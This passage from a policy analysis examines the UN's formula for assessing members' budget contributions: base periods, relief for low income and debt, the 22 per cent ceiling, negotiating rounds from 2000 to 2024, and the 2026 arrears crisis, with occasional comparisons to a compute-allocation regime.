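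Most of this delay comes from the averaging and the three-year cycle, but the wait for data has also persisted. The United Nations report lists the base period for every scale since 1946. From the 1962–1964 scale onwards, the newest income data were always from three years before the scale began. Statistical offices have become much faster since then, but the slowest countries still determine when the UN has a complete set of figures.

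The UN has changed the length of the base period many times. It used single years around 1950, averages of two or three years for most of the next two decades, and ten years for the scales from 1983 to 1994. The last of these scales, for 1992–1994, averaged incomes from 1980 to 1989, so by 1994 its data were on average 9.5 years old.

The present combination of three- and six-year periods began with the 2001–2003 scale, as a compromise between states that wanted a short period and those that wanted a long one. A long period limits how far a temporary boom or slump moves a state's rate. A short period is fairer to states whose economies have just collapsed, and it raises the rates of fast-growing states sooner.

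The Statistics Division has told the Committee that the base period is the most significant element of the formula, and that no choice of period is technically better than another. The members agreed only that a period, once chosen, should stay in use for as long as possible. Keeping it fixed at least prevents states from asking in each round for whichever period suits them.

Ukraine's rate rose from 0.056 to 0.074 per cent in the present scale, even though Russia had launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. Only one of the six years of data includes that war, and the economically weak years from 2014 to 2016, which counted in the previous scale, dropped out. Sudan's civil war began in April 2023, too late to affect its rate before 2028. National incomes usually change slowly enough for this delay to be tolerable, but countries' positions in AI computing may not.

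### The scheme of limits

The scheme of limits, which the UN applied from 1986 to 1998, slowed changes further. Its first three scales also used the ten-year base period, so two mechanisms delayed the full effect of a change in a country's economy on its bill.

If changes in each state's rate had been limited to, say, 10 per cent of its previous value, China's rate under the present scale would have risen from 15.254 per cent to 16.779 instead of 20.004, leaving 3.225 percentage points for other states to pay. Brazil's rate would have fallen to 1.812 per cent instead of 1.411, and Japan's to 7.230 instead of 6.930. Brazil and Japan would thus have paid part of China's share because their own rates were due to fall by more than the limit allowed.

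Those two states' additional payments would have covered only about 0.7 of the 3.225 points. The UN would have had to assign the rest to states that were still within their limits. Whenever one of these states reached its limit, the remaining points would have had to go to others, so the UN would have needed several rounds of redistribution before the total came to 100.

With a limit like this, a rate can also take decades to catch up. If the formula doubled a country's rate and each scale allowed a rise of 10 per cent, the country would reach the new rate only in the eighth scale. That scale would begin 21 years after the first, when the country's economy would probably have changed again.

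According to the Committee's brief account, the Assembly ended the scheme because it was complicated to operate and created distortions of its own. The Assembly removed half of it for the 1995–1997 scale and the rest for 1998–2000. States that the scheme had protected would then have to pay more, so for the last step the Assembly placed a 15 per cent limit on the allocation of additional points to developing countries that had benefited. Such a protective rule is easier to introduce than to remove, because after a few rounds some states are paying far less than they would under the formula alone.

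### Recalculating every year

Annual recalculation would also make changes more gradual, but by updating rates more often instead of holding them back. The Committee first considered the idea in 1997. Under the proposal, the Assembly would still fix the formula for three years, but the UN would rerun it before the second and third years with the newest year of data added and the oldest dropped. For 2026 the base periods would have been 2021–2023 and 2018–2023, and for 2027 they would be 2022–2024 and 2019–2024.

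The average age of the data would then stay at 4.75 years, instead of rising to 5.75 and then 6.75 over the life of a scale as it does now. Data would be one year newer on average and two years newer in the final year. The improvement would be modest because the averaging and the wait for data would continue.

Annual updating would do more to reduce the size of each change. At present, each new scale brings in three new years of data, which together have three quarters of the weight. With annual updates, it would bring in only one, with a quarter of the weight. Brazil's rate, which fell by 30 per cent in a single step, would probably have fallen in several smaller steps.

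The UN could also correct mistakes sooner. An estimated income now affects a state's bills for three years, even if the official figure appears a few months after the Assembly adopts the scale. In June 2024 the Division was relying on estimates for 36 states' 2022 figures but only 17 states' 2021 figures. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that official figures replace about half of the estimates within a year.

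Supporters on the Committee add that annual rates would be fairer to states hit by war, natural disaster or a pandemic, and would fit the UN's annual budget. They also expect the change to help with the jump at the income threshold, which seems only partly right. Annual updates would separate the jump from the effects of ordinary growth, but the jump would remain, and a country close to the threshold could cross it and fall back several times in the period that a single scale now covers.

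Many members of the Committee object that annual recalculation would make it harder for governments to plan, since they would know their rate for only one year at a time. Governments already face this problem before the first year of every scale, when the Assembly adopts the new rates in late December, and annual recalculation would repeat it every year.

Annual recalculation would also make peacekeeping harder to finance. The UN would have to send out peacekeeping bills at least twice a year, in January and July, each covering no more than six months, which could leave operations short of cash. International organisations that follow the UN scale might also struggle with rates that changed every year.

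Opponents also cite rule 160, which sets a three-year minimum between general revisions. This obstacle can be overcome, because the Assembly can amend its own rules of procedure, and the UN had annual scales in its early years.

The harder problem is that the Assembly would have to approve the rates every year. This would add little bargaining if delegates treated approval as a formality, but if they used it to reopen arguments about the formula or the data, they would have those arguments three times every three years instead of once. The Assembly could avoid this by letting the Committee update the rates on its own authority, and the Committee mentions "the degree of delegation to the Committee" in its list of drawbacks as something to settle. But the Assembly would then give up direct control over what each state pays in two years out of three.

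The UN can already do the calculations needed to update its scale more often. One annex to the UN's *Report of the Committee on Contributions, 85th session (2–20 June 2025)* (2025) contains a June 2025 update of the present scale, which the General Assembly had adopted six months earlier, and another compares the updated rates with the adopted ones. States continued to pay the adopted rates, but the UN had already done much of the statistical work that new rates for 2026 would have required.

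The Committee has been waiting for guidance from the General Assembly. In June 2025, it decided to study annual recalculation further "on the basis of any guidance thereon by the General Assembly" and put the whole method on the agenda for June 2026, according to the United Nations summary of the session. But the Assembly had given it no recent guidance before the last round either. When the Fifth Committee began its own work on the new scale in October 2024, several delegations opposed changing any element of the method, according to the United Nations' *Chair Calls for Fresh Ideas, Pragmatism to Tackle Many Challenges*.

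## What states negotiate every three years

The UN has used the same formula for all nine scales since 2001, but states' shares have changed a great deal. Between the last two scales, China's assessment rate rose by 31 per cent and Argentina's fell by 32 per cent. Delegates argue about the formula whenever a new scale is due, but so far they have always adopted it again.

### One formula, nine scales

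The General Assembly chose the elements of the formula in December 2000, in a bargain that also lowered the ceiling from 25 to 22 per cent. The Committee on Contributions used the same elements for the next seven scales, according to the United Nations report of 2024. The United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly resolutions 55/235 and 55/236*, which deals with peacekeeping rates, confirms that the 2025–2027 scale follows the same method.

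States used to change the settings more often. Of the eleven scales from 1974–1976 to 2001–2003, only the one for 1989–1991 kept all the settings of the scale before it. The Assembly raised the income threshold for relief from $1,500 to $2,600 in several steps. It raised the maximum cut from 60 to 85 per cent and later lowered it to 80, and it changed the floor, the ceiling and the base period.

One reason later negotiations were calmer may be that the Assembly replaced the dollar threshold with the world average income per head, starting with the 1995–1997 scale. The Assembly had to keep revising the fixed dollar amount as prices and incomes rose. The average is recalculated from new income data, so delegates have one fewer number to agree on.

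The next table covers the states that received low-income relief in each of the nine scales. Incomes are in dollars, not adjusted for inflation. Shares are percentages of world income after the debt deduction, averaged over the formula's two runs.

| Scale | Adopted | World average income per head | States receiving relief | Their share before relief | Their share after relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
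| 2001–2003 | 23 December 2000 | $4,851 | 132 | 18.577 | 10.120 |
| 2004–2006 | 23 December 2003 | $5,097 | 130 | 16.449 | 7.822 |
| 2007–2009 | 22 December 2006 | $5,630 | 132 | 17.713 | 8.426 |
| 2010–2012 | 24 December 2009 | $6,988 | 134 | 20.553 | 10.989 |
| 2013–2015 | 24 December 2012 | $8,647 | 130 | 19.839 | 10.241 |
| 2016–2018 | 23 December 2015 | $10,186 | 131 | 26.240 | 16.107 |
| 2019–2021 | 22 December 2018 | $10,440 | 130 | 28.589 | 18.942 |
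| 2022–2024 | 24 December 2021 | $10,944 | 131 | 35.739 | 26.306 |
| 2025–2027 | 24 December 2024 | $11,685 | 130 | 17.354 | 9.457 |

Between the scales for 2004–2006 and 2022–2024, the share these states had to pay after relief more than tripled. It then fell by almost two thirds in the next scale because China stopped being a net recipient of relief. The relief itself stayed between 7.9 and 10.1 points throughout.

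The latest change affected the four largest payers very differently. The last two columns show their current rates beside their unadjusted shares of world income.

| | Rate, 2022–2024 | Rate, 2025–2027 | Share of world income | Rate compared with income share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000 | 22.000 | 24.976 | 12 per cent lower |
| China | 15.254 | 20.004 | 18.448 | 8 per cent higher |
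| Japan | 8.033 | 6.930 | 5.500 | 26 per cent higher |
| Germany | 6.111 | 5.692 | 4.521 | 26 per cent higher |

The United States has paid the 22 per cent ceiling in all nine scales, and China is now two points below it. China's share of world income rose by only 10.6 per cent between the last two scales, which alone would have added about 1.6 points to its rate. The other 3.1 points of its increase came mostly from crossing the income threshold in the three-year run, which the Committee's report confirms in an annex. The annex gives China's income per head as $11,683 and the threshold, which is the world average, as $11,685.

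China's share rose by so many points that most other states had little reason to object. In the present scale, 81 states have lower rates than before, 59 have the same rate and 53 have a higher one. That probably made the scale easier to adopt, and a round in which many countries' rates rose at once would be a harder test of the formula.

### Who should get relief for low income

Committee members disagree most sharply about the income threshold. In its report, the Committee doesn't identify which members hold which view, but their arguments resemble those that governments make in the Fifth Committee.

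Some members say the relief was meant for low-income countries and now goes to far too many others. In the six-year run, 106 of the 133 recipients are middle-income countries by the World Bank's classification. The 51 recipients in the upper-middle-income group get 32.4 per cent of the relief. The number of recipients has stayed at about 130 since 2001, although their average income has roughly tripled in current dollars, from $1,112 to $3,265. These members say this is partly because poorer countries raise the world average when they grow, which also raises the threshold they have to cross.

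Other members want to keep the threshold as it is. They argue that the world average is a sound definition of low income, and that the formula already reduces a country's relief as its income rises and eventually makes it help pay for relief to others. They also note that total relief has just fallen, from 9.433 to 7.897 points. They say any change should improve the method and not be "designed solely to lessen the absorption of the burden" on richer states.

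The critics want to use one of the World Bank's income thresholds instead. At $4,125, the upper limit for lower-middle-income countries, relief in the six-year run would fall from 8.537 to 2.965 percentage points. That would save richer states about $190 million a year, based on the 2026 budget of $3.45 billion.

But a lower threshold would also hurt countries that the critics say they want to help. The formula cuts a state's share according to how far its income is below the threshold, so a lower threshold means a smaller cut for every state that still qualifies. India, whose income per head in these calculations is about $2,000, would still qualify. But unless the method for calculating the cut also changed, India's cut would shrink from about 66 to 41 per cent, and its share after this step would rise by three quarters, from about 1.05 to 1.84 per cent.

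The Committee has accepted two milder changes as possible, a debt-adjusted threshold and one fixed in real terms, but the Assembly has adopted neither.

### How to count debt, and which years to average

Debt relief shifts less than a tenth as many points as low-income relief, but the Committee's members argue about it at almost the same length. They disagree in particular about whether to count all of a country's external debt or only its public debt, whether to deduct a fixed part of the debt or what the country repaid, and whether developing countries that are rich lenders should get the deduction.

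When the Assembly introduced the deduction in 1986, during a debt crisis, the Committee would have preferred to count only public debt, but it lacked the data. In 1985 the World Bank had figures on public debt for 37 member states, whereas it now has them for 121. Supporters of the present method now argue that the deduction should include what private firms owe because national income includes what those firms earn. Opponents reply that firms borrow to grow, which increases a country's capacity to pay.

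The debate over whether to use actual repayments is even older than the present formula. In the mid-1990s the Committee agreed that the deduction should follow actual repayments, and the UN used them for the 1998 rates before going back to a fixed proportion of the debt in 1999. Members who favour actual repayments say these are the real burden on a country's income. Those who favour the fixed proportion say it does more for countries in the worst trouble, which can't repay and so would otherwise have nothing to deduct.

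Some members have proposed at least correcting the assumed repayment period. The formula uses eight years, but countries took about 9.5 years on average to repay their debt in 2017–2022. With the longer period, the UN would deduct 10.5 per cent of a country's debt each year instead of 12.5 per cent. By a rough calculation, this would shift about 0.12 percentage points, or $4 million of the 2026 budget, back to the countries that receive the relief. Members haven't agreed on even this small correction, although the data for it are available.

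Some members also objected that most of the debt relief in recent scales went to upper-middle-income countries, including some that lend large sums abroad. They wanted to explore deducting only net debt, which is what a country owes minus what it is owed. The Statistics Division said it didn't have enough comparable data to do this.

Members also disagree about the base period, and in 2021 the pandemic tested the present compromise between short and long periods. That year the Committee considered including indicators for 2020 and 2021 in the calculation, according to the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (2022). The Assembly kept the usual periods, which ended in 2019, so the rates for 2022–2024 did not reflect the pandemic.

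### The Group of 77 and China

The Group of 77 and China defends almost every element of the formula. In October 2021, Guinea's representative, speaking for the group, listed the elements it considered "not negotiable": the base period, the income measure, exchange rates, both kinds of relief, the floor and the cap for the least developed countries. The group did want the Assembly to review the general ceiling, because it benefits a single state and conflicts with capacity to pay.

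The group's main argument is that its members already pay much more than they used to. Their combined share rose from 27.27 per cent in the 2022–2024 scale to 30.98 per cent in the present one. According to a United Nations account of the debate in October 2024, Uganda's representative described the increase as more than threefold in ten years. China's representative said it was "not fair" that the burden was constantly shifting to developing countries while the share of developed countries declined.

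China's rate rose by 4.750 percentage points between the two scales, while the group's total rose by only 3.71. Without China, the group's share fell from about 12.0 to 11.0 per cent. The formula has shifted costs to developing countries mainly by shifting them to China, whose increase is worth about $164 million a year on the 2026 budget.

The group's position can still be reasonable for its poorer members. India or Nigeria would risk a good deal by reopening the threshold, and each gains from belonging to a bloc that refuses to reopen anything on the list. States that receive low-income relief also outnumber the others by about two to one in the Assembly, where each state has one vote, so they could easily defeat a proposal to cut that relief.

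### The states above the threshold

The richer states want a formula that follows income more closely. In the 2021 debate, Britain's representative asked for refinements to base the method "firmly on the principle of capacity to pay", and South Korea's spoke of updating and modernising the scales. The American representative wanted to discuss the discounts that were intended for developing countries but also go to some wealthy states.

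He may have been thinking of peacekeeping, since delegates discuss its rates in the same rounds. The UN derives these rates from the scale of assessments by giving most states discounts and charging the cost of those discounts to the five permanent members of the Security Council. In a UN bill for a peacekeeping mission in early 2026, the United Arab Emirates pays 0.531 per cent instead of its regular 0.574, while China pays 23.77 per cent and the United States 26.14.

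Both sides appeal to capacity to pay but define it differently. The richer states argue that a country with 5 per cent of the world's income has 5 per cent of its capacity to pay, and that large departures from that share need a good reason. The Committee members who want income per head to count for more argue that capacity also depends on how many people share the income.

Still, the richer states haven't pressed their case hard in public. In October 2024, Australia's representative, speaking also for Canada and New Zealand, said the formula was "not perfect and could be refined" but that all 193 members had agreed to it. The European Union called for compromise. The richer states can afford the sums involved. Japan's rate, for example, is 1.43 percentage points above its share of world income, which costs it about $49 million a year.

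### A limit on the premium

In 2022 some members of the Committee proposed a new element called a safeguard measure. They had noticed that the rates of most states above the threshold were about 30 per cent higher than their shares of world income. The measure would stop any state's rate from exceeding its income share by more than a fixed proportion. The Statistics Division has tested limits of 20 and 30 per cent.

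With a 20 per cent limit, Japan could pay no more than

5.500 × 1.20 = 6.600 per cent

instead of 6.930. Germany's rate would fall from 5.692 to 5.425. Other states would have to take on the points that these countries no longer paid.

When some members raised concerns, the Statistics Division said that the safeguard was quite unlike the old scheme of limits. It compared the safeguard to the cap for the least developed countries, which it said had operated successfully for many years. The old scheme tied a state's new rate to its previous one, whereas the safeguard would tie it to current income, so a fast-growing country's rate could still rise as quickly as its income.

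Opponents on the Committee call a limit on the premium a major change to the formula. They argue that the premium exists largely because richer states pay for low-income relief, so limiting it would take back that relief. This is correct but incomplete, because how much relief would be taken back depends on the numbers.

On the figures for 2025–2027, a 20 per cent limit would take about 2.1 points off the richer states' rates. Suppose the UN added these points proportionally to the rates of the states still below their own limits, while sparing the United States and the countries at the floor or at the cap for the least developed. China would take on almost two thirds of the points, and its rate would rise to about 21.4 per cent. India's would rise from 1.106 to about 1.18 per cent. All the remaining states apart from Russia would together pay less than 0.7 points more, compared with the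 7.9 points that low-income relief shifts. The limit would therefore cancel only a small part of the relief for poorer countries.

A 30 per cent limit on the premium would now have almost no effect. The premium has fallen from about 31 per cent in the 2022–2024 scale to about 26 per cent in the current scale because China now helps pay for the relief. Judging by Australia's figures, the premium was still about 30 per cent in the six-year run but only 22 per cent in the three-year run. If China stays above the threshold, the premium could fall to nearly 20 per cent in the next scale even without a limit.

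The Statistics Division also tested a version with limits of 30 per cent above and 60 per cent below a state's income share. The report doesn't explain how the lower limit would work. If it means that no rate could be more than 60 per cent below the income share, Pakistan's rate would have to rise from 0.123 to 0.160 per cent and Nigeria's from 0.150 to 0.177 per cent. The opponents' objection would then be much more justified than it is against an upper limit alone.

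Some members responded by proposing a limit that would protect only the Group of 77 and China. Former communist countries with economies in transition wouldn't have to take on any of the points. If this limit also depended on income shares, it would benefit the group's richest members, such as Singapore and Saudi Arabia, which pay the full premium, but not its poorer members, which already pay far less than their income shares. The Committee asked for figures on this idea too, and in June 2025 it again postponed a decision on safeguards, according to a United Nations summary of that session.

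### The 2024 round

The last round began in June 2024, when the Committee took up the formula review that the Assembly had requested three years earlier. It discussed every element, recorded the disagreements and ran the existing formula on the new data "for information".

This calculation gave every government its precise new rate under the old formula four months before the debate, so each could work out what a proposed change would cost it. That makes the proposals easier for delegates to understand but harder to accept, because governments that would pay more know it in advance. People may find it easier to agree on a fair formula if they have to choose it before they know what they would pay under it.

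The Fifth Committee opened its debate in October. Uganda, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, rejected any change to the formula, and Uruguay's representative repeated that its elements were not negotiable. Russia's representative said Russia had many questions about the economic and population figures. Informal talks then produced a draft General Assembly resolution that kept all the existing elements, and the committee's chair submitted it on 20 December.

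The Fifth Committee approved the draft in the recorded vote that Russia had requested, and on 24 December the UN General Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/249. After six months of deliberation, all 193 rates in the resolution were identical to those in the June calculation, to the third decimal place.

In the resolution, the Assembly concedes that the method "can be enhanced" and asks the Committee to review the elements again and report by the main part of its 82nd session, in the autumn of 2027. In a familiar pattern, the Assembly asks its experts for recommendations, and the experts postpone the disputed questions until the Assembly gives them guidance. The old formula stays in force in the meantime, and each body can say it is waiting for the other.

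### The rounds of 2018 and 2021

The two previous rounds ended in the same way. On 22 December 2018 the Assembly adopted resolution 73/271, which kept the formula for 2019–2021 and led to another review of its elements. In a companion resolution, the Assembly recognised that the method for setting peacekeeping rates needed reform and put off a review of the discount levels until 2021.

States took much the same positions in the Fifth Committee on 4 October 2021 as they did three years later, according to the UN General Assembly record. South Africa wanted the method "kept intact", and Peru opposed any change because the difficult situation of many developing countries was unlikely to improve in the next three years. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, asked for stronger relief for developing countries. The Committee was supposed to finish all its work by 10 December, but the Assembly did not adopt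 the scale until 24 December. It kept the usual formula, acknowledged that the formula could be improved and requested a new review by the 2024 session.

The Assembly adopted all nine scales between 22 and 24 December. Keeping the formula therefore doesn't seem to have produced early agreement, although the timing has other causes. Delegates negotiate the scale alongside the budget and dozens of other texts, and a state that hopes for a concession has little reason to settle before the deadline. The formula has, however, given states a result they can fall back on when time runs out.

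China's position could change before the next round. In 2021 it was below the threshold in both runs and stood to gain from larger relief. If it is above the threshold in both runs in 2027, it will no longer receive relief and will share the richer states' interest in keeping the cost down, at least until its own rate reaches 22 per cent. The ceiling, which China's own group wants the Assembly to review, would then protect China as well.

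## The ceiling for the largest payer, and the use of unpaid dues

The maximum assessment rate has fallen from 39.89 per cent in 1946 to 22 per cent now, and the American rate has fallen with it. The General Assembly last lowered the maximum after the United States had made the reduction a condition for paying its debts to the UN.

### From 39.89 to 25 per cent

The United Nations report of 2024 lists the ceiling for every scale. The ceiling stayed at 39.89 per cent through 1949, then fell every year until it reached 33.33 per cent in 1954. It then declined slowly to 31.52 per cent for 1971–1973. The scale for 1974–1976 made the largest single cut, to 25 per cent, a decision that Inter Press Service dates to 1972. The same scale halved the minimum rate and increased the relief for poorer countries, so the richer states below the ceiling presumably took on most of the share that the United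 States no longer paid.

From 1956 to 1976 the UN had a second ceiling, which protected small rich countries. No country could owe more per inhabitant than the largest payer, the United States. Every cut in the American rate lowered this ceiling too. The Assembly voted in November 1974 to abolish it.

The main ceiling then stayed at 25 per cent for 27 years. In the 1997 negotiations, the United States asked for 22 per cent by 1998 and 20 per cent by 2000, according to United Nations (1997). *Assembly adopts United Nations budget* reports that the Assembly kept 25 per cent but agreed to consider reopening the scale in 1998, depending partly on whether members had paid their dues.

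### The American conditions

By then the United States owed so much that it risked losing its vote in the Assembly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). In November 1999 Congress passed the Helms-Biden legislation, which authorised $926 million over three years for arrears to international organisations, but with conditions. Before the government could pay the instalment for 2000, the Assembly had to meet conditions that included lowering the regular budget ceiling to 22 per cent and the American share of peacekeeping costs to 25 per cent, according to the United Nations' *Assembly Approves New Scale of Assessments* (2000). This instalment was worth $582 million. The BBC reported that the UN put the American debt at about $1.5 billion.

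Other governments resisted lowering the ceiling. In October 2000 France's representative, speaking for the European Union, wanted to keep it at 25 per cent, according to a United Nations (2000) summary. Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador, later described the European position as "We don't want to pay more so you can pay less." In the US State Department's *Transcript* (2000) of his press briefing, he says that opposition grew during the year because one country after another passed a national budget that assumed the United States would still pay 25 per cent, and that some refused to find even an extra million dollars.

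Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, solved this problem by offering $34 million, about 3 per cent of the UN budget for 2001, on condition that the states reached a deal. The money would cover the American reduction for one year and give other governments time to budget for higher dues. The UN can't accept dues from private citizens, so Turner had to pay the American government, which would then pay the UN (Aita, 2000, *Reformed UN Dues Scale "a Tremendous Achievement," Holbrooke Says*). The UN General Assembly adopted its resolution without a vote on 23 December 2000. The resolution simply notes that the United States had decided to pay the extra 3 per cent.

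### Who paid for the reduction

Holbrooke called the talks on dividing Turner's money "brutal". An annex to the resolution gives the result as credits against members' dues for 2001, in percentage points of the budget. The next table sets some of them against the new assessment rates:

| | Rate, 2001 | Credit | Rate after credit, 2001 | Rate, 2002 | Rate, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 19.629 | none | 19.629 | 19.669 | 19.516 |
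| France | 6.503 | 0.220 | 6.283 | 6.516 | 6.466 |
| Brazil | 2.231 | 0.529 | 1.702 | 2.093 | 2.390 |
| South Korea | 1.728 | 0.410 | 1.318 | 1.866 | 1.851 |
| China | 1.541 | 0.059 | 1.482 | 1.545 | 1.532 |
| Poland | 0.353 | 0.084 | 0.269 | 0.319 | 0.378 |

Japan received none of the money, although it would have received a quarter if the states had divided it in proportion to their 2001 rates. Canada also received none, and Holbrooke praised it for leaving its part to countries that needed it more. Brazil and South Korea together received 31 per cent, about six times their proportional share. For Brazil and Poland, the credit and the lower rate for 2002 spread one large increase over three steps.

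After 2001 the other members had to cover the three points. Under the formula's usual rule, Japan would have taken on about 0.75 of a point, Germany 0.38 and France 0.25. The new scale also used newer income data and a different base period, so the actual effect on each country cannot be isolated. China's rate rose from 0.995 to 1.541 per cent. Russia accepted a rate of 1.200 per cent, which Holbrooke said was much higher than its economic statistics justified. The European Union's combined rate rose by only 0.3 points, according to the Global Policy Forum.

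The formula of 2000 was only partly a product of statistics. Some states volunteered to pay more, a private citizen paid for the first year, and the United States, the largest payer, got the change it wanted by withholding money. Australia's representative told the Assembly that the ceiling was a political element of the scale and that the United States now had to pay its arrears in return.

The Assembly couldn't make the United States promise this. Holbrooke refused any text that bound his country to pay, arguing that it would violate the American constitution. The Assembly instead urged all members to settle their arrears and decided to review the ceiling at the end of 2003, "depending on the status of contributions and arrears". This was a weak threat, because raising the rate of a state that isn't paying increases its debt without bringing in money. The ceiling has remained at 22 per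 cent in every scale since.

The Assembly didn't fully meet the American conditions either. It reduced the American share of peacekeeping costs to about 27 per cent, but Congress wanted 25. From fiscal year 2001 to 2016, Congress temporarily raised its own limit on peacekeeping payments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2024). The limit then returned to 25 per cent, and the United States stopped paying the part of its assessment above it. At the 2024 rate of 26.94 per cent, that part came to about $118 million a year on a peacekeeping budget of $6.1 billion. By April 2024 the unpaid amounts totalled more than $1.1 billion.

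### Why the cost to other states varies

The points that the ceiling moves to other states have varied by a factor of eleven. The United Nations report gives the amounts since 2007. Adding them to 22 gives the American share just before the UN applies the ceiling:

| Scale | Points moved to other states | American share before the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | 8.467 | 30.467 |
| 2010–2012 | 5.625 | 27.625 |
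| 2013–2015 | 2.489 | 24.489 |
| 2016–2018 | 0.762 | 22.762 |
| 2019–2021 | 1.838 | 23.838 |
| 2022–2024 | 2.841 | 24.841 |
| 2024 update | 3.283 | 25.283 |

The number of points the ceiling moves depends on how far the United States' share of debt-adjusted world income exceeds 22 per cent. That share falls when other economies grow faster or when the dollar weakens. Suppose the United States earns $25 trillion and the rest of the world earns $75 trillion. The American share is 25 per cent, so the ceiling moves 3 points. If every other currency gains 10 per cent against the dollar, the rest of the world's income becomes $82.5 trillion and the American share drops to 23.3 per cent. The ceiling then moves only 1.3 points, although no country's output has changed.

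The scale for 2016–2018 used incomes from 2008 to 2013, when the dollar was fairly weak and China was growing much faster than the United States. The dollar later strengthened, and the ceiling again shifted more percentage points from the United States to other members.

These figures also understate the ceiling's value to the United States, because they leave out its exemption from paying for low-income relief. With neither the ceiling nor the exemption, its rate would be about 28.5 per cent, so the full benefit is about 6.5 points. That is $224 million a year on the 2026 budget, compared with $113 million for the 3.283 points in the table.

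### Losing the vote under Article 19

Under Article 19 of the Charter, a state loses its Assembly vote once its arrears reach two full years of contributions. This is the Charter's only penalty for unpaid dues, and the Assembly can waive it if the state failed to pay because of conditions beyond its control.

In June 2024 the Comoros, which pays the minimum rate, owed $492,710 and had to pay at least $380,484 to avoid losing its vote, so it could owe about $112,000 and still vote. That is far more than two years of regular budget dues at the minimum rate ($31,509 a year), because the test also counts bills for peacekeeping and other UN accounts. Under the same test, the United States could owe billions of dollars and still vote.

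A state can also stay just below the limit indefinitely and keep its vote. The penalty applies only in the Assembly, so a permanent member of the Security Council would keep its veto.

Article 19 mostly affects small or troubled countries. Five states were over the limit in June 2024: Afghanistan, the Comoros, Sao Tome and Principe, Somalia and Venezuela. The first four had asked for exemptions, and together they owed $2.9 million, less than a thousandth of the $4.4 billion that all members owed the UN. The Committee on Contributions recommended exemptions for three of them. It couldn't agree on Afghanistan, partly because some of the committee's members thought the political questions went beyond its technical role.

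By then, the Comoros had been over the limit for 32 years in a row and Sao Tome and Principe for 37. Somalia had also been over it for 32 years, but it had already cleared more than half of its debt under a ten-year payment plan submitted in 2023. Some members of the Committee wanted the Assembly to require such plans from states that ask for exemptions.

### The payment crisis of 2026

In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned all members of "imminent financial collapse" and said that cash for the regular budget could run out by July. The United States then owed nearly $2.2 billion to the regular budget, and Venezuela, with the next-largest arrears, owed $38 million, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026). The Biden administration had left office without paying the second half of the 2024 dues, and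 the Trump administration had so far paid nothing.

Some delay in American payments is routine. The State Department defers many of its UN payments, a practice that goes back to withholdings under President Reagan, and the American and UN fiscal years differ. But at the start of 2026 the American debt was almost three times the country's regular budget dues of $767 million for the year.

Over the year the United States reduced what it owed to the regular budget, while its peacekeeping debt grew. The amounts are in billions of dollars:

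| Date in 2026 | Owed to the regular budget | Owed for peacekeeping |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | 2.196 | 1.8 |
| 30 April | 2.037 | 2.247 |
| August | more than 2 | 3 |
| 30 September | 1.31 | 2.95 |

The February figures come from the Associated Press's *US pays about $160 million of the nearly $4 billion it owes* (2026). The payment of about $160 million was the first of the year, and only 55 states had paid in full by the due date of 8 February. The April figures come from the Congressional Research Service, and the September figures from Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026).

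In April the Trump administration reportedly sent other members a document listing its conditions for further payments. It offered to pay a "significant" part of its dues in 2026 if the Secretary-General changed the UN pension system and cut more senior posts, among other reforms.

On 30 June the Assembly changed a financial rule that had made the shortage worse. As Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) explains, the UN had to return unspent money to its members even if it had never received that money. Suppose the Assembly approves a budget of $100 million but members pay only $85 million, so the UN freezes hiring and spends only that amount. Under the old rule, the remaining $15 million counted as unspent, and the UN had to return it to members. A shortfall in one year could therefore cause another in a later year. The new rule doesn't cancel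 anyone's debt, and the Congressional Research Service describes it as temporary help with the cash shortage.

In August the State Department notified Congress that it planned to pay $725 million to the regular budget and $125 million for peacekeeping in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The United States then owed about $5 billion (Amiri and Lee, 2026, *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*). The $725 million arrived in mid-September, a week before the new Assembly session opened, along with $102 million for peacekeeping. A UN spokesman said that the United States was no longer at risk of losing its vote in 2027 (UNN, *The US paid off part of its debt to the UN*). An American official had said in August that payments would depend on continued UN reform, so the threat to the vote may not have been the main reason for paying. But the United States has restored its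 position under Article 19 while still owing more than $4 billion.

China also pays late, but in 2026 it still paid most of its dues. It paid $641.4 million of about $690 million to the regular budget on 1 September, almost seven months after the due date. The United States and China together account for 42 per cent of the scale, so the UN had to manage for much of 2026 with little money from its two largest payers.

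More small and medium-sized payers have kept up with their dues. By 30 September, 141 states had paid their regular budget dues in full, up from 136 a year earlier, according to Press Trust of India's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). Unpaid regular budget dues fell to $1.46 billion, and one state owed over 90 per cent of that. Members owed $4.1 billion for peacekeeping, about 88 per cent of it owed by two states.

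The American arrears have also affected organisations outside the UN budget. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons lacked a quarter of its annual budget in November and may have to pause its work in Syria, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026).

The International Labour Organization has received no American dues since 2023 and has applied a small penalty of its own. An American customarily holds one of its deputy director-general posts. The organization's head, Gilbert Houngbo, said on 16 November that the post was vacant because the United States hadn't paid, according to El Financiero's *Organización Internacional del Trabajo ‘ventila’ a EU y le exige liquidar adeudos* (2026). He expected a decision on the post within about a month if no payment came.

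### Is the ceiling fair or prudent?

Critics, including the Group of 77 and China, see the ceiling as an exception to capacity to pay that benefits one rich state, partly at the expense of much poorer ones such as India and Nigeria.

The United States' 22 per cent share is the largest, but it is well short of half and below the country's share of world income. According to the Congressional Research Service, some US policymakers complain that the country provides the bulk of UN funding but has little influence over the budget. Others reply that the assessment is roughly in line with the country's share of world income and helps the United States achieve its goals at the UN.

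A stronger argument for the ceiling is that the UN shouldn't depend too heavily on any one member. The US failure to pay in 2026 supports this argument, since at an assessment rate of 28.5 per cent the country would have owed about $983 million and left a larger gap. Removing the ceiling would make assessments fairer but the UN's income less secure. This danger is particular to systems that members pay into, since a holder in a compute regime would breach its quota by using too much compute.

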